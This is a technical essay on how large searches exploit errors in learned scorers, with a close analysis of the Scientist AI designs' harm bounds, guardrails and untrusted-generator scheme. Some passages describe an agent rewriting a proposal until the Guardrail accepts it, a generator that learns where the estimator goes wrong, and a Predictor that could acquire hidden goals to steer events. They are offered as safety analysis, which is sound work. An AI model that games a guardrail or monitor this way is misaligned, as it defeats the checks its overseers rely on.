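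average overestimate ≤ √(C × ε²),

where C is the generator's average of w². Huang and colleagues call C the coverage coefficient. It is large when a rule often returns outputs that the generator rarely writes.

For best-of-N without ties, C is N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the scorer's typical error ε is 0.05. The overestimate is then at most 0.35 at N = 100. At N = 1,000 the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

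Huang and colleagues' rule, InferenceTimePessimism, maximizes the average score minus a penalty that grows with C, known as χ² regularization. The weights that maximize this objective are zero below a cutoff and proportional to (score − cutoff) above it. Because they grow linearly with the score, one huge score counts for much less than it does under exponential weights. The program draws from this distribution by rejection sampling, accepting each candidate with a probability proportional to its weight.

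In the pool of 1,000 theories, a cutoff of 0 gives the overrated theory a weight of 8 and the good ones a combined weight of 200. The rule returns a right theory 77% of the time, or 75% if the overrated theory scores 12. That is much better than exponential weights on raw scores, but a weaker penalty raises the cutoff, and once the cutoff passes 4, only the overrated theory is left.

The penalty sets a fixed target distribution, and extra samples only help the program approximate it more closely, so Huang and colleagues can prove that quality doesn't keep falling as N grows. When they tested the pessimistic rule on GSM8K with OASST, an open reward model, its accuracy did not fall, while the accuracy of plain best-of-N rose and then fell. They also report that the rule's best result beat that of best-of-N in several settings. Yu and colleagues conclude from the same experiments that the rule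 struggled in most cases to beat best-of-N with an ideal N. Matching that result is still useful, because an operator rarely knows the ideal N.

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every rule of this type, even one with access to the generator's probability for each output. In the worst case, any such rule falls short of the ideal selection it is compared with by at least ¼ × √(C × ε²), where C is now the coverage coefficient of that ideal selection (the proof requires C to be at least 16). Suppose the ideal is to return one particular theory that the generator writes once in 1,000 samples. C is then 1,000, and with a typical error of 0.01 the worst-case shortfall is at least about 0.08. The scorer could be badly wrong about that theory and still have a small ε², because the theory contributes only a thousandth of the average.

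### Judging the tail from the scores alone

Best-of-Tails, which Hsu, Lei and Chen proposed in 2026, adjusts its pessimism to the pool of candidates. As Gui and colleagues describe it, the rule estimates the shape of the upper tail of the scores and uses the estimate to choose between optimistic and pessimistic selection. It uses the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of each of the top k scores to the (k+1)th score. A large average indicates a heavy tail, which calls for more pessimism. The rule's penalties come from the Tsallis family, which includes the KL penalty behind exponential weights and the χ² penalty behind straight-line weights.

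The tail estimate needs no labeled answers. But each score combines the theory's quality with the scorer's error, so a heavy tail could come from large errors or from a few exceptionally good theories.

Results on PPE give indirect evidence that this matters. When Gui and colleagues used only the spread of the top scores to predict where a cap on N would help, they did no better than guessing. Their measure of the top of the ranking, which used labeled answers, placed the case where the cap helped above the one where it didn't in 98% of pairs. But this didn't test Best-of-Tails itself, because the spread isn't the Hill estimate and the dataset lacked the normalized scores the rule requires.

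### Preferring candidates that resemble the others

Minimum-Bayes-risk decoding, an older method from machine translation, ignores the scorer and returns the candidate most similar to the rest of the pool on average. Jinnai and colleagues combined it with best-of-N by choosing the candidate with the highest

score + β × (average similarity to all candidates in the pool).

A sentence-embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The added term favors answers near the center of the pool over odd ones that happen to score well.

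With up to 128 candidates per prompt, the combined rule beat plain best-of-N in most settings, as measured by a separate gold model. Its advantage was largest with large pools and weak scorers. The two rules performed about equally well when the scorer was trained on 4,000 clean comparisons, so the combined rule seems to help mainly by compensating for a poor scorer.

Jinnai and colleagues chose β on 1,000 development prompts for each scorer and dataset. The best values ranged from 0.05 to 20, partly because scorers use different scales. Ten prompts were enough to find a value that beat best-of-N. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because the program compares every pair of candidates. A pool of 128 has 8,128 pairs and a pool of 10,000 has about 50 million, though faster approximations exist.

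Penalizing answers with a low probability under the generator barely improved on best-of-N. An answer's probability was only weakly related to how central it was in the pool. Changing "I will" to "I'll", for example, can change an answer's probability without changing its meaning.

### Caution, a penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues' rule, which they call caution, tries to detect answers that the scorer isn't equipped to judge. Their scorer is a neural network, and its early layers turn each answer into an internal representation. They train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce this representation for ordinary answers from the generator. On an unusual answer the predictor does worse, and the size of its error becomes the penalty:

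cautious score = score − λ × (prediction error)²

The program returns the candidate with the highest cautious score. Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled answers, but nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong.

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers per question, and OASST scored them. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K training questions, not on data from the other two benchmarks. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks are outside mathematics. Each cell gives accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

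| Benchmark | Scorer alone | Scorer with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the caution penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 points. On the other two benchmarks, the program did best when it ignored the scorer completely and returned the most familiar answer. The results therefore reflect the scorer's weakness as much as the penalty's strength.

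Some of the gain from caution probably comes from formatting. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final answer after a row of hash marks. In one example, the answer scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and lacked this line, and caution lowered it to 996th place. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that caution alone helps on easy problems partly by filtering out badly formatted answers. An accuracy of 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard also suggests a formatting problem, because many of its tasks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would do far better. The scorer may have given higher scores to answers that never stated a choice in the required form.

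Yu and colleagues also varied the weight of the penalty on GSM8K, from 0 (scorer alone) to 1 (penalty alone). Accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% at 0, 76.0% at 0.4, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% at 1, so any fairly heavy penalty worked. When the predictor instead had to reproduce the output of a random network, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, so the penalty apparently has to depend on features that the scorer uses. The predictors that reproduced the representation most closely gave slightly lower accuracy, probably because they also reproduced it well for unusual answers and so no longer flagged them.

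In an additional GSM8K comparison, Yu and colleagues report that caution was more stable in large pools than χ² regularization, soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson. Combining it with any of these was about as stable as using it alone. They ran this single comparison themselves, on the benchmark for which they had trained the predictor.

### What the operator has to supply

| Rule | Additional models | Labeled answers | Additional computing |
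|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several scorers | To train the scorers | One scoring pass per extra scorer |
| Soft best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson | None | To choose the strength | Very little |
| HedgeTune, cap on N | None | Yes, from the same task and generator | None once N is set |
| InferenceTimePessimism | None | To choose the penalty | Some rejected samples |
| Best-of-Tails | None | None for the tail estimate | Very little |
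| Minimum Bayes risk with scores | A similarity model | A few, to choose β | Every pair of candidates |
| Caution | A predictor network | To choose λ | About one extra scoring pass |

Nearly every rule has a setting that controls how far to trust the scorer, and choosing it well requires answers of known quality. A scorer that passes Gui and colleagues' check at N = 32 may still be unsafe at N = 1,000.

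In a search over theories, an operator could get these answers from questions that science has already settled, but the generator and scorer were probably trained on text about the accepted answers. They won't be as familiar with the right theory when a question is still open.

### A new theory is unfamiliar by nature

Several of these rules treat an unusual candidate's score as probably wrong. This makes sense in school mathematics, where correct solutions to a word problem tend to look alike. But an important new theory may be unlike anything the generator usually writes, and such a rule would then penalize it.

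The penalties that worked best in the caution trial would be severe in a search for theories. Yu and colleagues scaled both the score and the penalty to a standard deviation of 1. If the two weights add up to 1, a penalty weight of 0.8 leaves 0.2 for the score, so one standard deviation of unfamiliarity cancels four standard deviations of score. A theory two standard deviations less familiar than another would need a score eight standard deviations higher to match it, which would almost never happen if scores are Gaussian.

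Similarity to the pool has the same effect. Suppose 99 of 100 candidates are rewordings of the accepted theory, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the new theory has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. The new theory then has to outscore them by about 0.39 × β to win. The 99 rewordings reflect what the generator tends to write and add no evidence that the accepted theory is right.

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified model that excludes this conflict by assumption. In the model, the scorer is accurate on familiar features and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, and true quality depends only on the familiar features, so penalizing unfamiliar features does not reduce true quality. They present the model as an illustration, not a realistic description of language, but its assumption fails for discoveries, where an unfamiliar feature does affect quality.

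Rules without an explicit penalty for novelty can't fully avoid the problem. A theory that the generator writes once in a million samples has a coverage coefficient of a million and barely affects the scorer's measured error. Huang and colleagues' worst-case limit allows for a scorer that is accurate on average but completely wrong about this theory. If the theory scores high, it could be a discovery or an error, and there is no way to tell which from the scores. Yu and colleagues criticize the χ² penalty for treating all unusual answers alike, including better ones, but caution has the same problem if the better answer is unfamiliar to its predictor.

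Tuning the penalty for average accuracy favors a heavy penalty whenever discoveries are rare. If the right theory is unfamiliar in 2% of the test questions, rejecting every unfamiliar theory lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. Caution gained 9.6 points on GSM8K at N = 512, and a gain of that size could easily outweigh the loss. To protect discoveries, the operator would have to measure accuracy separately on questions with surprising answers, or give those questions more weight.

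It is better to test candidates by a method that doesn't use the scorer. Suppose a laboratory tests the five highest-scoring theories in the pool of 1,000. The overrated theory fails its test. The other four are each right 80% of the time, so if they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one is right is 99.8%. Plain best-of-N had no chance of success with the same scores. With an external check, the laboratory can risk trying a few unfamiliar theories, because each mistake wastes only one experiment. Yu and colleagues describe caution as the reverse of curiosity, a technique that rewards a learning system for seeking out situations it predicts badly. Some curiosity may work better than caution when tests are easy to run.

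This works only while there are fewer overrated theories than tests. If 100 wrong theories outscore the good ones, all five tests go to wrong theories. A laboratory could divide its tests between the plain ranking and a cautious one, so that neither the scorer's errors nor the penalty's bias determines every choice. But some theories can't be tested cheaply, and for those the operator still has to decide how heavily to penalize unfamiliarity.

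None of these trials measured how often a rule discards a correct answer because it is unusual, and none followed selection with an external check. The MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard trials tested caution on unfamiliar questions, but they didn't test whether it would keep a correct answer that was unfamiliar. A more direct test would be to train the generator, scorer and predictor only on text written before a surprising discovery, add the correct theory to the pool, and record where each rule ranks it.

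## Where Scientist AI designs select among theories

LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, was still building the system in March 2026, and the design has changed from paper to paper. In each version, one part proposes many explanations and a learned estimator judges how probable each one is. How much damage errors in these estimates can do depends on whether the system averages the estimates, compares them with a threshold or keeps the most extreme one.

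### Drawing theories in proportion to an estimate

In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues propose a world model that generates causal theories of the data and an inference machine that answers questions. The inference machine, a second neural network, learns from examples simulated with those theories and then estimates the probability of any answer to any question. Its estimates should approach the average of all the theories' predictions, each weighted by its theory's posterior probability.

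The team would train the world model as a generative flow network, with each theory's prior times its likelihood as the reward. The network should then generate theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities, so no step keeps only the top-scoring theory.

But the likelihood is usually too hard to compute exactly, so in the plan the inference machine estimates it. If the inference machine overestimates a theory's log-likelihood by 5 nats, the world model will learn to generate that theory about 150 times too often. The inference machine will then train on examples simulated with that theory.

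Bengio and colleagues also discuss the opposite error, in which the network underrates a theory. A detailed theory gives high probability to only a few configurations of the data, and a network with limited computing power may fail to find them. They therefore expect the system to prefer chemistry to quantum physics for large molecules, much as human scientists do.

The world model can also miss a good theory. The team compares training the model to mapping all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. They would supply every existing human theory as a candidate, which protects against overlooking known ideas but doesn't help find theories that no one has proposed.

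The plan discusses overoptimization, as Goodhart's law, in connection with agents that maximize rewards. The team also warns that an agent planning inside an overconfident world model can find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. They propose tracking uncertainty and acting cautiously. This depends on sound uncertainty estimates, and in this design the network that estimates the likelihoods also helps determine how much uncertainty remains.

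### Searching for explanations and experiments

For hard questions, the inference machine in the 2025 plan searches for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of its answer. An explanation that raises an answer's probability from 60% to 99% does well in this search whether or not the increase is justified. Bengio and colleagues also want the statements in an explanation to be jointly probable, which should exclude some bad explanations, but the system has to estimate that probability too.

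Lowering the "temperature" of a generative flow network can turn it into an approximate optimizer. At a temperature of 1, the network samples a candidate with twice the reward of another twice as often. At 0.1, it samples that candidate 1,024 times as often, which is close to taking the maximum.

The system would also propose experiments, favoring those with high information gain, meaning that their results should do a lot to distinguish rival theories. Suppose two theories are equally probable, and one predicts a positive result with 90% probability while the other predicts it with 10%. The average prediction is 50%. If the first theory is true, a positive result adds log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 nats, and a negative one subtracts 1.61 nats. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.37 nats, and it is the same if the second theory is true.

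Computing the information gain of every possible experiment would take too long, so another network learns to predict it from simulated experiments. Selection then favors experiments whose information gain this network overestimates. Such a mistake may waste an experiment, but the real result still provides an external check on the theories, which the search for explanations lacks.

### A harm bound that takes the maximum

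Averaging can understate a danger when the true theory still has a small posterior. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) therefore derives a more cautious bound, which takes a maximum over theories:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over i of [P(theory i | data) × P(harm | theory i)] / (δ × P(true theory))

Here P(true theory) is the prior probability of the true theory, which must be among the candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every point as the data accumulate.

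The proof first shows that an exact Bayesian's posterior on the true theory rarely falls far below its starting value. Let r be 1 divided by that posterior. Each new observation multiplies r by the observation's probability under the posterior-weighted average of all the theories, divided by its probability under the true theory. If the true theory generates the data, this factor averages at most 1, because the true theory's probabilities cancel and those of the weighted average add up to at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that r ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.

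With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The product of its posterior and its harm probability can't exceed the largest such product among all the theories, so its harm probability is then at most that largest product divided by δ times its prior.

Suppose one theory has 99.9% of the posterior and predicts no harm, while a rival has 0.1% and predicts a 2% chance of harm. The posterior-weighted average probability of harm is 0.002%. If δ is 5% and the true theory's prior was 1%, the bound is (0.001 × 0.02) / (0.05 × 0.01), or 4%, which is 2,000 times the average.

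The same paper shows that the true theory probably stays on a shortlist of plausible theories if the cutoff is low enough. In this example, a shortlist of every theory with a posterior of at least 0.05% contains the true one with 95% probability. An operator could then use the highest harm probability on the shortlist, which is 2%. Posteriors add up to at most 1, so the shortlist has at most 2,000 theories.

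An operator doesn't know the true theory's prior and would have to assume a lower limit for it. If the prior halves with each bit of length, a 1,000-bit theory has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Dividing by a number that small makes the bound useless unless harm is almost impossible under every theory.

With learned estimates, the maximum tends to pick a theory whose posterior or harm probability the network overestimates. The bound is then too high, and the system blocks harmless actions. Adding theories cannot lower the maximum unless they take posterior probability from the others, so a larger search generally makes this rule more cautious. The dangerous errors are underestimating the true theory's posterior or harm probability and never generating that theory. The theorem covers neither error because it assumes exact posteriors over a set that contains the true theory.

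### A generator that nobody has to trust

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator that has to approve them before they have any effect. They say only the estimator has to be neutral, so the generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments. Their overview doesn't include the score needed for approval.

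They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trustworthy verifier. The verifier can benefit from the prover's advice without trusting it.

The comparison depends on soundness, which means that in an interactive proof, a false claim passes with at most a small probability, whatever the prover does. If that probability is one third, twenty independent repetitions with fresh random questions reduce it to about 1 in 3.5 billion. A learned estimator has no such limit on its worst mistakes. Bengio and colleagues also designed the inference machine to give identical answers to identical queries, so if it accepts a faulty argument once, repeating the query won't expose the mistake.

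A neutral estimator has no goal that depends on which argument succeeds, so it won't deliberately distort its answers. But it can still be wrong about one argument in a thousand, and a generator that writes thousands of arguments will produce some that the estimator misjudges.

### Explanations that should all agree

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues has four parts. The Predictor estimates probabilities, and the Explainer proposes statements that might help the Predictor. The Scaffold is ordinary code that calls both and decides what to release. The Guardrail is a Predictor that the Scaffold uses to estimate harm.

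In training, the Explainer suggests hidden causes of the records in the data. For the record "author A wrote that compound C lowers blood pressure," one of its suggestions must be that compound C does lower blood pressure. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these suggestions and learns from how well they account for the records. The paper calls the Explainer a device for saving computation, "not an independent source of truth", and doesn't specify a separate training objective for it. An objective that rewarded explanations the Predictor rates highly would also reward those it rates highly by mistake.

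At run time, the Predictor can answer a question directly or with the Explainer's help. To help, the Explainer generates several sets of statements. For each set, the Predictor evaluates whether each statement is true and uses the results to answer the question. The system then returns the average of these answers.

The Predictor never has to assume that a proposed statement is true. If z is any statement at all, the laws of probability require that

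P(answer) = P(z) × P(answer | z) + P(not z) × P(answer | not z)

An exact Predictor would therefore give the same final probability whichever statements the Explainer chose, so a dishonest Explainer could do no harm. This is the best argument for not requiring the generator to be trustworthy.

A real Predictor won't be fully consistent. Suppose it gives one statement a 50% chance of being true, and gives the answer a 50% chance if the statement is true and 10% if it is false. The formula then gives the answer a probability of 30%. For a second statement, the same three numbers are 80%, 60% and 10%, and the formula gives 50%. At least one of these results is wrong, and the choice of statement changes the answer's probability by 20 points. Averaging over several explanations cancels some of the inconsistency. But if a program keeps the explanation that yields the highest confidence or the lowest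 risk, it selects for the Predictor's errors.

### Thresholds on harm

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Guardrail to compare the probability of a specified harm H if it releases the answer with the probability if it withholds it:

extra risk = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold)

The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). A negative difference counts as zero. The Scaffold withholds the answer if the extra risk reaches a threshold α.

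Raising the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 adds 0.69 nats of extra risk, the same as raising it from 10% to 18%. With α = 0.5, the Scaffold would withhold the answer in both cases. If the network estimated the raised probability in the first case at 1.2 in 10,000 instead of 2 in 10,000, the extra risk would be 0.18, and the answer would pass because of an error of 0.008 percentage points. If the network underestimates the original and raised probabilities by the same factor, the error largely cancels.

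The 2025 plan by Bengio and colleagues proposed a different guardrail, which would estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. If one of 20 equally plausible interpretations forbids an action and the rest allow it, that probability is 100%, while the average across the interpretations is 5%. Like the 2024 bound, the guardrail's estimate is closer to a maximum than to an average.

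A threshold applies to each answer separately. Bengio and colleagues point out that many acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable total risk. If 500 answers each add 0.01 nats to the log-odds of harm and the effects accumulate, the odds rise by a factor of about 150. Their design therefore sets a second limit for the whole deployment, but the threshold on single answers doesn't guarantee that the system stays within it.

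### Ranking answers and choosing among forecasts

The Scaffold may also rank candidates. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit, audited criteria, which can include the training loss, accuracy on fixed tests or the Predictor's own harm estimates. Choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted harm is best-of-N selection, and it favors candidates whose harm the Predictor underestimates. The requirement doesn't limit the number of candidates.

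A similar choice arises when a forecast affects what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the system publishes a forecast of 5%, but a forecast of 90% would cause a panic that makes failure 90% likely. Both forecasts are self-consistent. To find such forecasts, the Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of failure if the system published a given number, and looks for numbers that match the estimate. If it finds several, it may choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. If it finds none, it can choose the number with the smallest mismatch.

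With ten bits of precision, there are about a thousand possible forecasts. Errors in the Predictor's replies can make some of these look self-consistent when they aren't, and the Scaffold may then select one of them because its predicted harm is low. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem. They also suggest choosing instead the self-consistent forecast that is least specific about the future, regardless of its consequences.

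| Step | Rule | Most damaging error |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 harm bound | Maximum over theories | The true theory is missing or underrated |
| Generating theories (2025) | Sampling in proportion to the posterior | The inference machine overrates a wrong theory |
| Answering questions (2025) | Weighted average | Overrated theories share a wrong prediction |
| Searching for explanations (2025) | Favors those that reduce uncertainty | Unjustified confidence |
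| Choosing experiments (2025) | Favors high information gain | Information gain is overrated |
| Generator and estimator (March 2026) | Approval, with no stated rule | The estimator overrates a bad argument |
| Explanations at run time (2026) | Average | The Predictor is inconsistent |
| Guardrail (2026) | Threshold | The Predictor underrates harm |
| Scaffold ranking (2026) | Best value of an audited criterion | The criterion overrates the winner |
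| Self-consistent forecasts (2026) | Audited choice or smallest mismatch | The Predictor misjudges the effects of a forecast |

As the pool grows, errors tend to make the 2024 bound too strict, because it uses the highest harm estimate. They tend to make the candidate chosen by a ranking on predicted harm look safer than it is, because the ranking selects the lowest estimate.

### Why the search sits outside the Predictor

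Bengio and colleagues put search and decisions in the Scaffold to keep goals out of the Predictor. If training rewarded predictions for their effects on the world, the Predictor could learn to steer events, and its goals would be hidden in its weights. They therefore forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of releasing a prediction. The Scaffold's decisions may depend on consequences, but only through criteria that people can read in its code.

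This also answers the objection, raised in the paper itself, that competitive AI systems must search, use tools and run experiments. The Scaffold or people can do these things, while the Predictor only answers questions. Fornasiere and colleagues add that the separation lets designers focus on making one component neutral without giving up creative thought in the other.

The argument is sound about hidden goals. But an audit of the Scaffold checks the selection rule, and best-of-N selection goes wrong through errors in the harm predictions that the rule compares. An auditor can confirm that the code returns the candidate with the lowest predicted harm without learning whether that prediction is right.

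### What the safety theorem covers

The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that adds too much risk of harm even with the Guardrail in place:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

To define R, they group randomly initialized Predictors by training loss and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot must get past the Guardrail on 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, independently of the others, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all of them. The theorem doesn't assume independence, so this number is only an illustration.

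The paper excludes several kinds of harm from its guarantees:

- uncoordinated honest mistakes due to too little data or computing
- adversarial queries and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the system's input
- unsafe Scaffolds that turn the Predictor into part of an agent
- deliberate misuse
- interactions among several Predictors

It also measures safety against the exact posterior, which may itself overlook a danger that the data don't reveal.

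These exclusions cover most of the ways selection could cause harm. The winner of a large search can owe its rank to a single error in its score, even if that error isn't part of a coordinated pattern. An agent that keeps rewriting a proposal until the Guardrail accepts it is a source of adversarial queries, and the loop that lets it try again is part of the Scaffold. The theorem can therefore hold while a search over many candidates regularly returns overrated ones. The paper's accuracy results don't rule this out either, because its guarantee against unwarranted confidence applies to the usual distribution of queries.

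### Objections and replies

One objection in the 2026 paper is that a Predictor might contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasons into words and that the Predictor assigns a probability to each one. If a plausible explanation doesn't support its conclusion, these probabilities will be inconsistent, which training penalizes. They accept that this solves only part of the problem, because some knowledge may never appear in words. Checking for consistency also won't catch every error, since wrong probabilities can be consistent with each other.

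Another objection is that nobody can compute the exact posterior. The team replies that approximation errors call for wide safety margins and for withholding answers when uncertainty is large, but don't give the Predictor any reason to steer the world. This addresses the worry about motives, but a Scaffold that selects the lowest of many harm estimates can still choose a dangerous candidate without either network having a motive. Wider margins would help if they grow with the number of candidates.

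### Experiments so far

The 2025 plan and the two 2026 papers report no experiments on the full design or on its selection steps. The closest evidence in the 2025 plan comes from earlier work with generative flow networks, which learned to sample causal models approximately from a posterior. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers had tried these methods only in narrow domains, on theories short enough for a network much smaller than frontier models to generate. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was underway and that they were evaluating each component as they went.

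The later paper by Bengio and colleagues doesn't yet include a complete algorithm for preparing the training data, and it leaves efficient approximation of the posterior and tests of the Predictor's caution to future work. It does propose inspecting the Explainer's suggestions, checking whether the Predictor gives the same answer to paraphrased questions, and searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training loss. A test of selection would also have to vary the number of candidates and compare the winners' estimated probabilities with known answers.

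## What selection does to a Scientist AI's estimates

Until someone runs such a test, the case for trusting a Scientist AI's probabilities after a search rests on theory. The main accuracy guarantee from Bengio and colleagues, which they call epistemic caution, is that with enough training, the Predictor should rarely be confident when the exact posterior isn't. But such errors can still be common among the candidates that large searches select, even if they are rare among single queries.

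### What epistemic caution promises

The definition of epistemic caution depends on a level ρ. With ρ = 10%, a query counts as a failure if the Predictor assigns a probability above 95% when the exact posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the exact posterior is above 10%. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of failures among the queries it receives in use falls toward zero as training continues.

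The proof depends almost entirely on Bengio and colleagues' assumption that differences of any fixed size between the Predictor's probability and the posterior become rare among the queries that arise in use. Every failure involves a difference of more than ρ/2, so failures must become rare too.

Some large errors don't count as failures. Theory D in the opening example scored 45% when its true probability was 10%, but 45% isn't a confident estimate, so the error isn't a failure at any ρ. With ρ = 1%, the Predictor could estimate a 0.9% risk of disaster as 0.01% without failing. A guardrail against rare disasters needs a much smaller ρ, which takes more training to reach.

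Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies to a distribution of queries, not to each query. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual queries. They compare these queries to the untested conditions in which well-established scientific theories have turned out to be wrong, and suggest using more conservative estimates where safety is at stake.

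### One in 10,000 isn't rare in a pool of 10,000

Suppose the Predictor wrongly rates a fraction ε of the generator's theories as nearly certain. The chance that a pool of N independent theories contains at least one of these is

1 − (1 − ε)^N

If the scorer has an independent probability ε of 1 in 10,000 of overrating each theory, the chance that it overrates at least one is 0.1% for 10 theories, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. When it does overrate one, a program that keeps the top-rated theory will tend to return that one, because few others score as high.

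The risk also depends on how many theories deserve to be rated nearly certain. The table assumes that the program picks at random among all the theories that receive this rating.

| Theories rightly rated nearly certain | Winner confidently wrong, N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.1% | 9.1% |

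When ten theories are rightly rated nearly certain for each one wrongly rated so, the risk levels off at 9.1%. On an open scientific question, the data may not make any theory nearly certain, and then the first row applies. Laboratories would also most want to search thousands of theories on such questions. Keeping the risk in the first row at 1% with 10,000 candidates would require an ε of about 1 in a million.

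### Does the guarantee already cover selected queries?

Bengio and colleagues could reply that their assumption covers search, because they define the distribution of queries by the process that selects queries at run time. If the Scaffold runs a search, the distribution includes whatever queries the search produces, and they assume that confident errors become rare there too.

This is formally correct, but it doesn't specify what counts as a query. A search over 10,000 theories makes 10,000 scoring queries and releases one answer. If every scoring query counts, the failure rate can stay at one in 10,000 while 63% of released answers are confidently wrong. If only released answers count, the operator gets the guarantee they want, but meeting it may require an error rate among candidates that is N times lower.

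For independent samples and a fixed N, the guarantee for released answers follows from the one for candidates. The winner can be a failure only if the pool contains one, so the failure rate among winners is at most N × ε, which goes to zero if training drives ε to zero. But operators may search more as their models improve. If ten times as much training cuts ε to a third, and the operator also searches ten times as many theories, the average number of overrated theories in a pool more than triples.

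The assumption also treats the distribution of queries as fixed during training, since in the paper's notation it depends on the amount of data but not on the training step. With a search, the winning theory depends on the current Predictor's errors, so the selected queries differ for each version of the Predictor. Further training may correct the errors that one version's searches would have found, but the next version's searches will favor whatever errors remain. Requiring the Predictor to be accurate on queries that keep shifting toward its own errors is much stronger than requiring it to be accurate on questions chosen in advance. It is also harder to test, because the winners of one version's searches aren't a fair sample of the next version's.

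### A proof checker and a learned estimator

The comparison Fornasiere and colleagues draw with proof systems depends on the same difference between every case and the average case. A correct checker for formal proofs rejects every invalid proof, even if an untrusted prover submits a billion of them, so the size of the search doesn't matter.

In the interactive proof with twenty repetitions described earlier, the chance that at least one of a million attempts to get a false claim accepted succeeds is at most 0.03%. A learned estimator has no such bound, and a generator that has learned where the estimator goes wrong may need only one attempt.

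Some of the results that Fornasiere and colleagues cite concern proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen places. This works because the prover must write the proof in a redundant format, in which a false claim causes errors in many places. An argument in English doesn't have this redundancy. If one sentence in a fifty-sentence argument is false, checking five at random finds it only 10% of the time. The Predictor could check all fifty, but the argument would still pass if it misjudged the false one.

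The comparison does hold for some theories. If a theory is a program whose likelihood a computer can calculate, or a claim comes with a formal proof, an exact checker can replace the learned estimator and nobody needs to trust the generator. Fornasiere and colleagues also cite proposals for AI systems to debate each other. A rival that searches for flaws would help if flaws are easier to expose than to hide. But if a learned estimator judges the debate, it can misjudge the rebuttal as well as the original argument.

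### Averaging, consistency and abstention

The 2026 design has other defenses against a single bad estimate, such as averaging the Predictor's answers across several sets of explanatory statements. If one set leads to 99% and four others lead to 10%, the average is 28%. Five sets can average 95% only if each leads to at least 75%, so one bad explanation can't produce near certainty.

However, all five sets concern the same candidate theory. If the Predictor misinterprets a sentence in the theory itself, all five answers may be too high, and a large search will favor theories misinterpreted in this way. Averaging therefore protects better against errors in the explanations than against errors about the theory.

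Bengio and colleagues also argue that a bad explanation makes the Predictor's probabilities inconsistent, which training penalizes. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measured how consistent seven current language models are without such training. In one type of problem, the model reads an inspection log and must infer which of three faults is present. It is asked separately for the probability of an event, of each fault, and of the event given each fault. By the laws of probability, the answers about faults imply a second estimate of the event's probability, which should match the direct answer.

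The two estimates differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. In log-odds, the gap was about three times as large for Gemini 3.8 Flash as for GPT-6.1 Sol, and almost five times as large for Claude Haiku 5.5. Asking the same question in different words removed some of the inconsistency, but some persisted in four of the seven models.

Inconsistency between the two estimates was a useful warning of error. In every model, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the estimates clearly disagreed as when they nearly agreed. Part of this is automatic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Even when they nearly agreed, the direct answer was still off by 0.21 to 0.41 nats on average, or about 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

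Reasoning through hidden causes was not always better than answering directly. When Gemini's two estimates clearly disagreed, the one based on causes was closer to the truth 64% of the time. But for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the estimate based on causes had a larger average error than the direct one.

A consistency check would still allow a larger search. If it caught 90% of the wrong ratings of near certainty, ε would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. A pool would then need 100,000 theories, rather than 10,000, to have a 63% chance of containing one with an uncaught error of this kind. But Potash compared the models on only 95 problems, with true probabilities between 10% and 90%, so the results don't show how many of these errors a check would catch.

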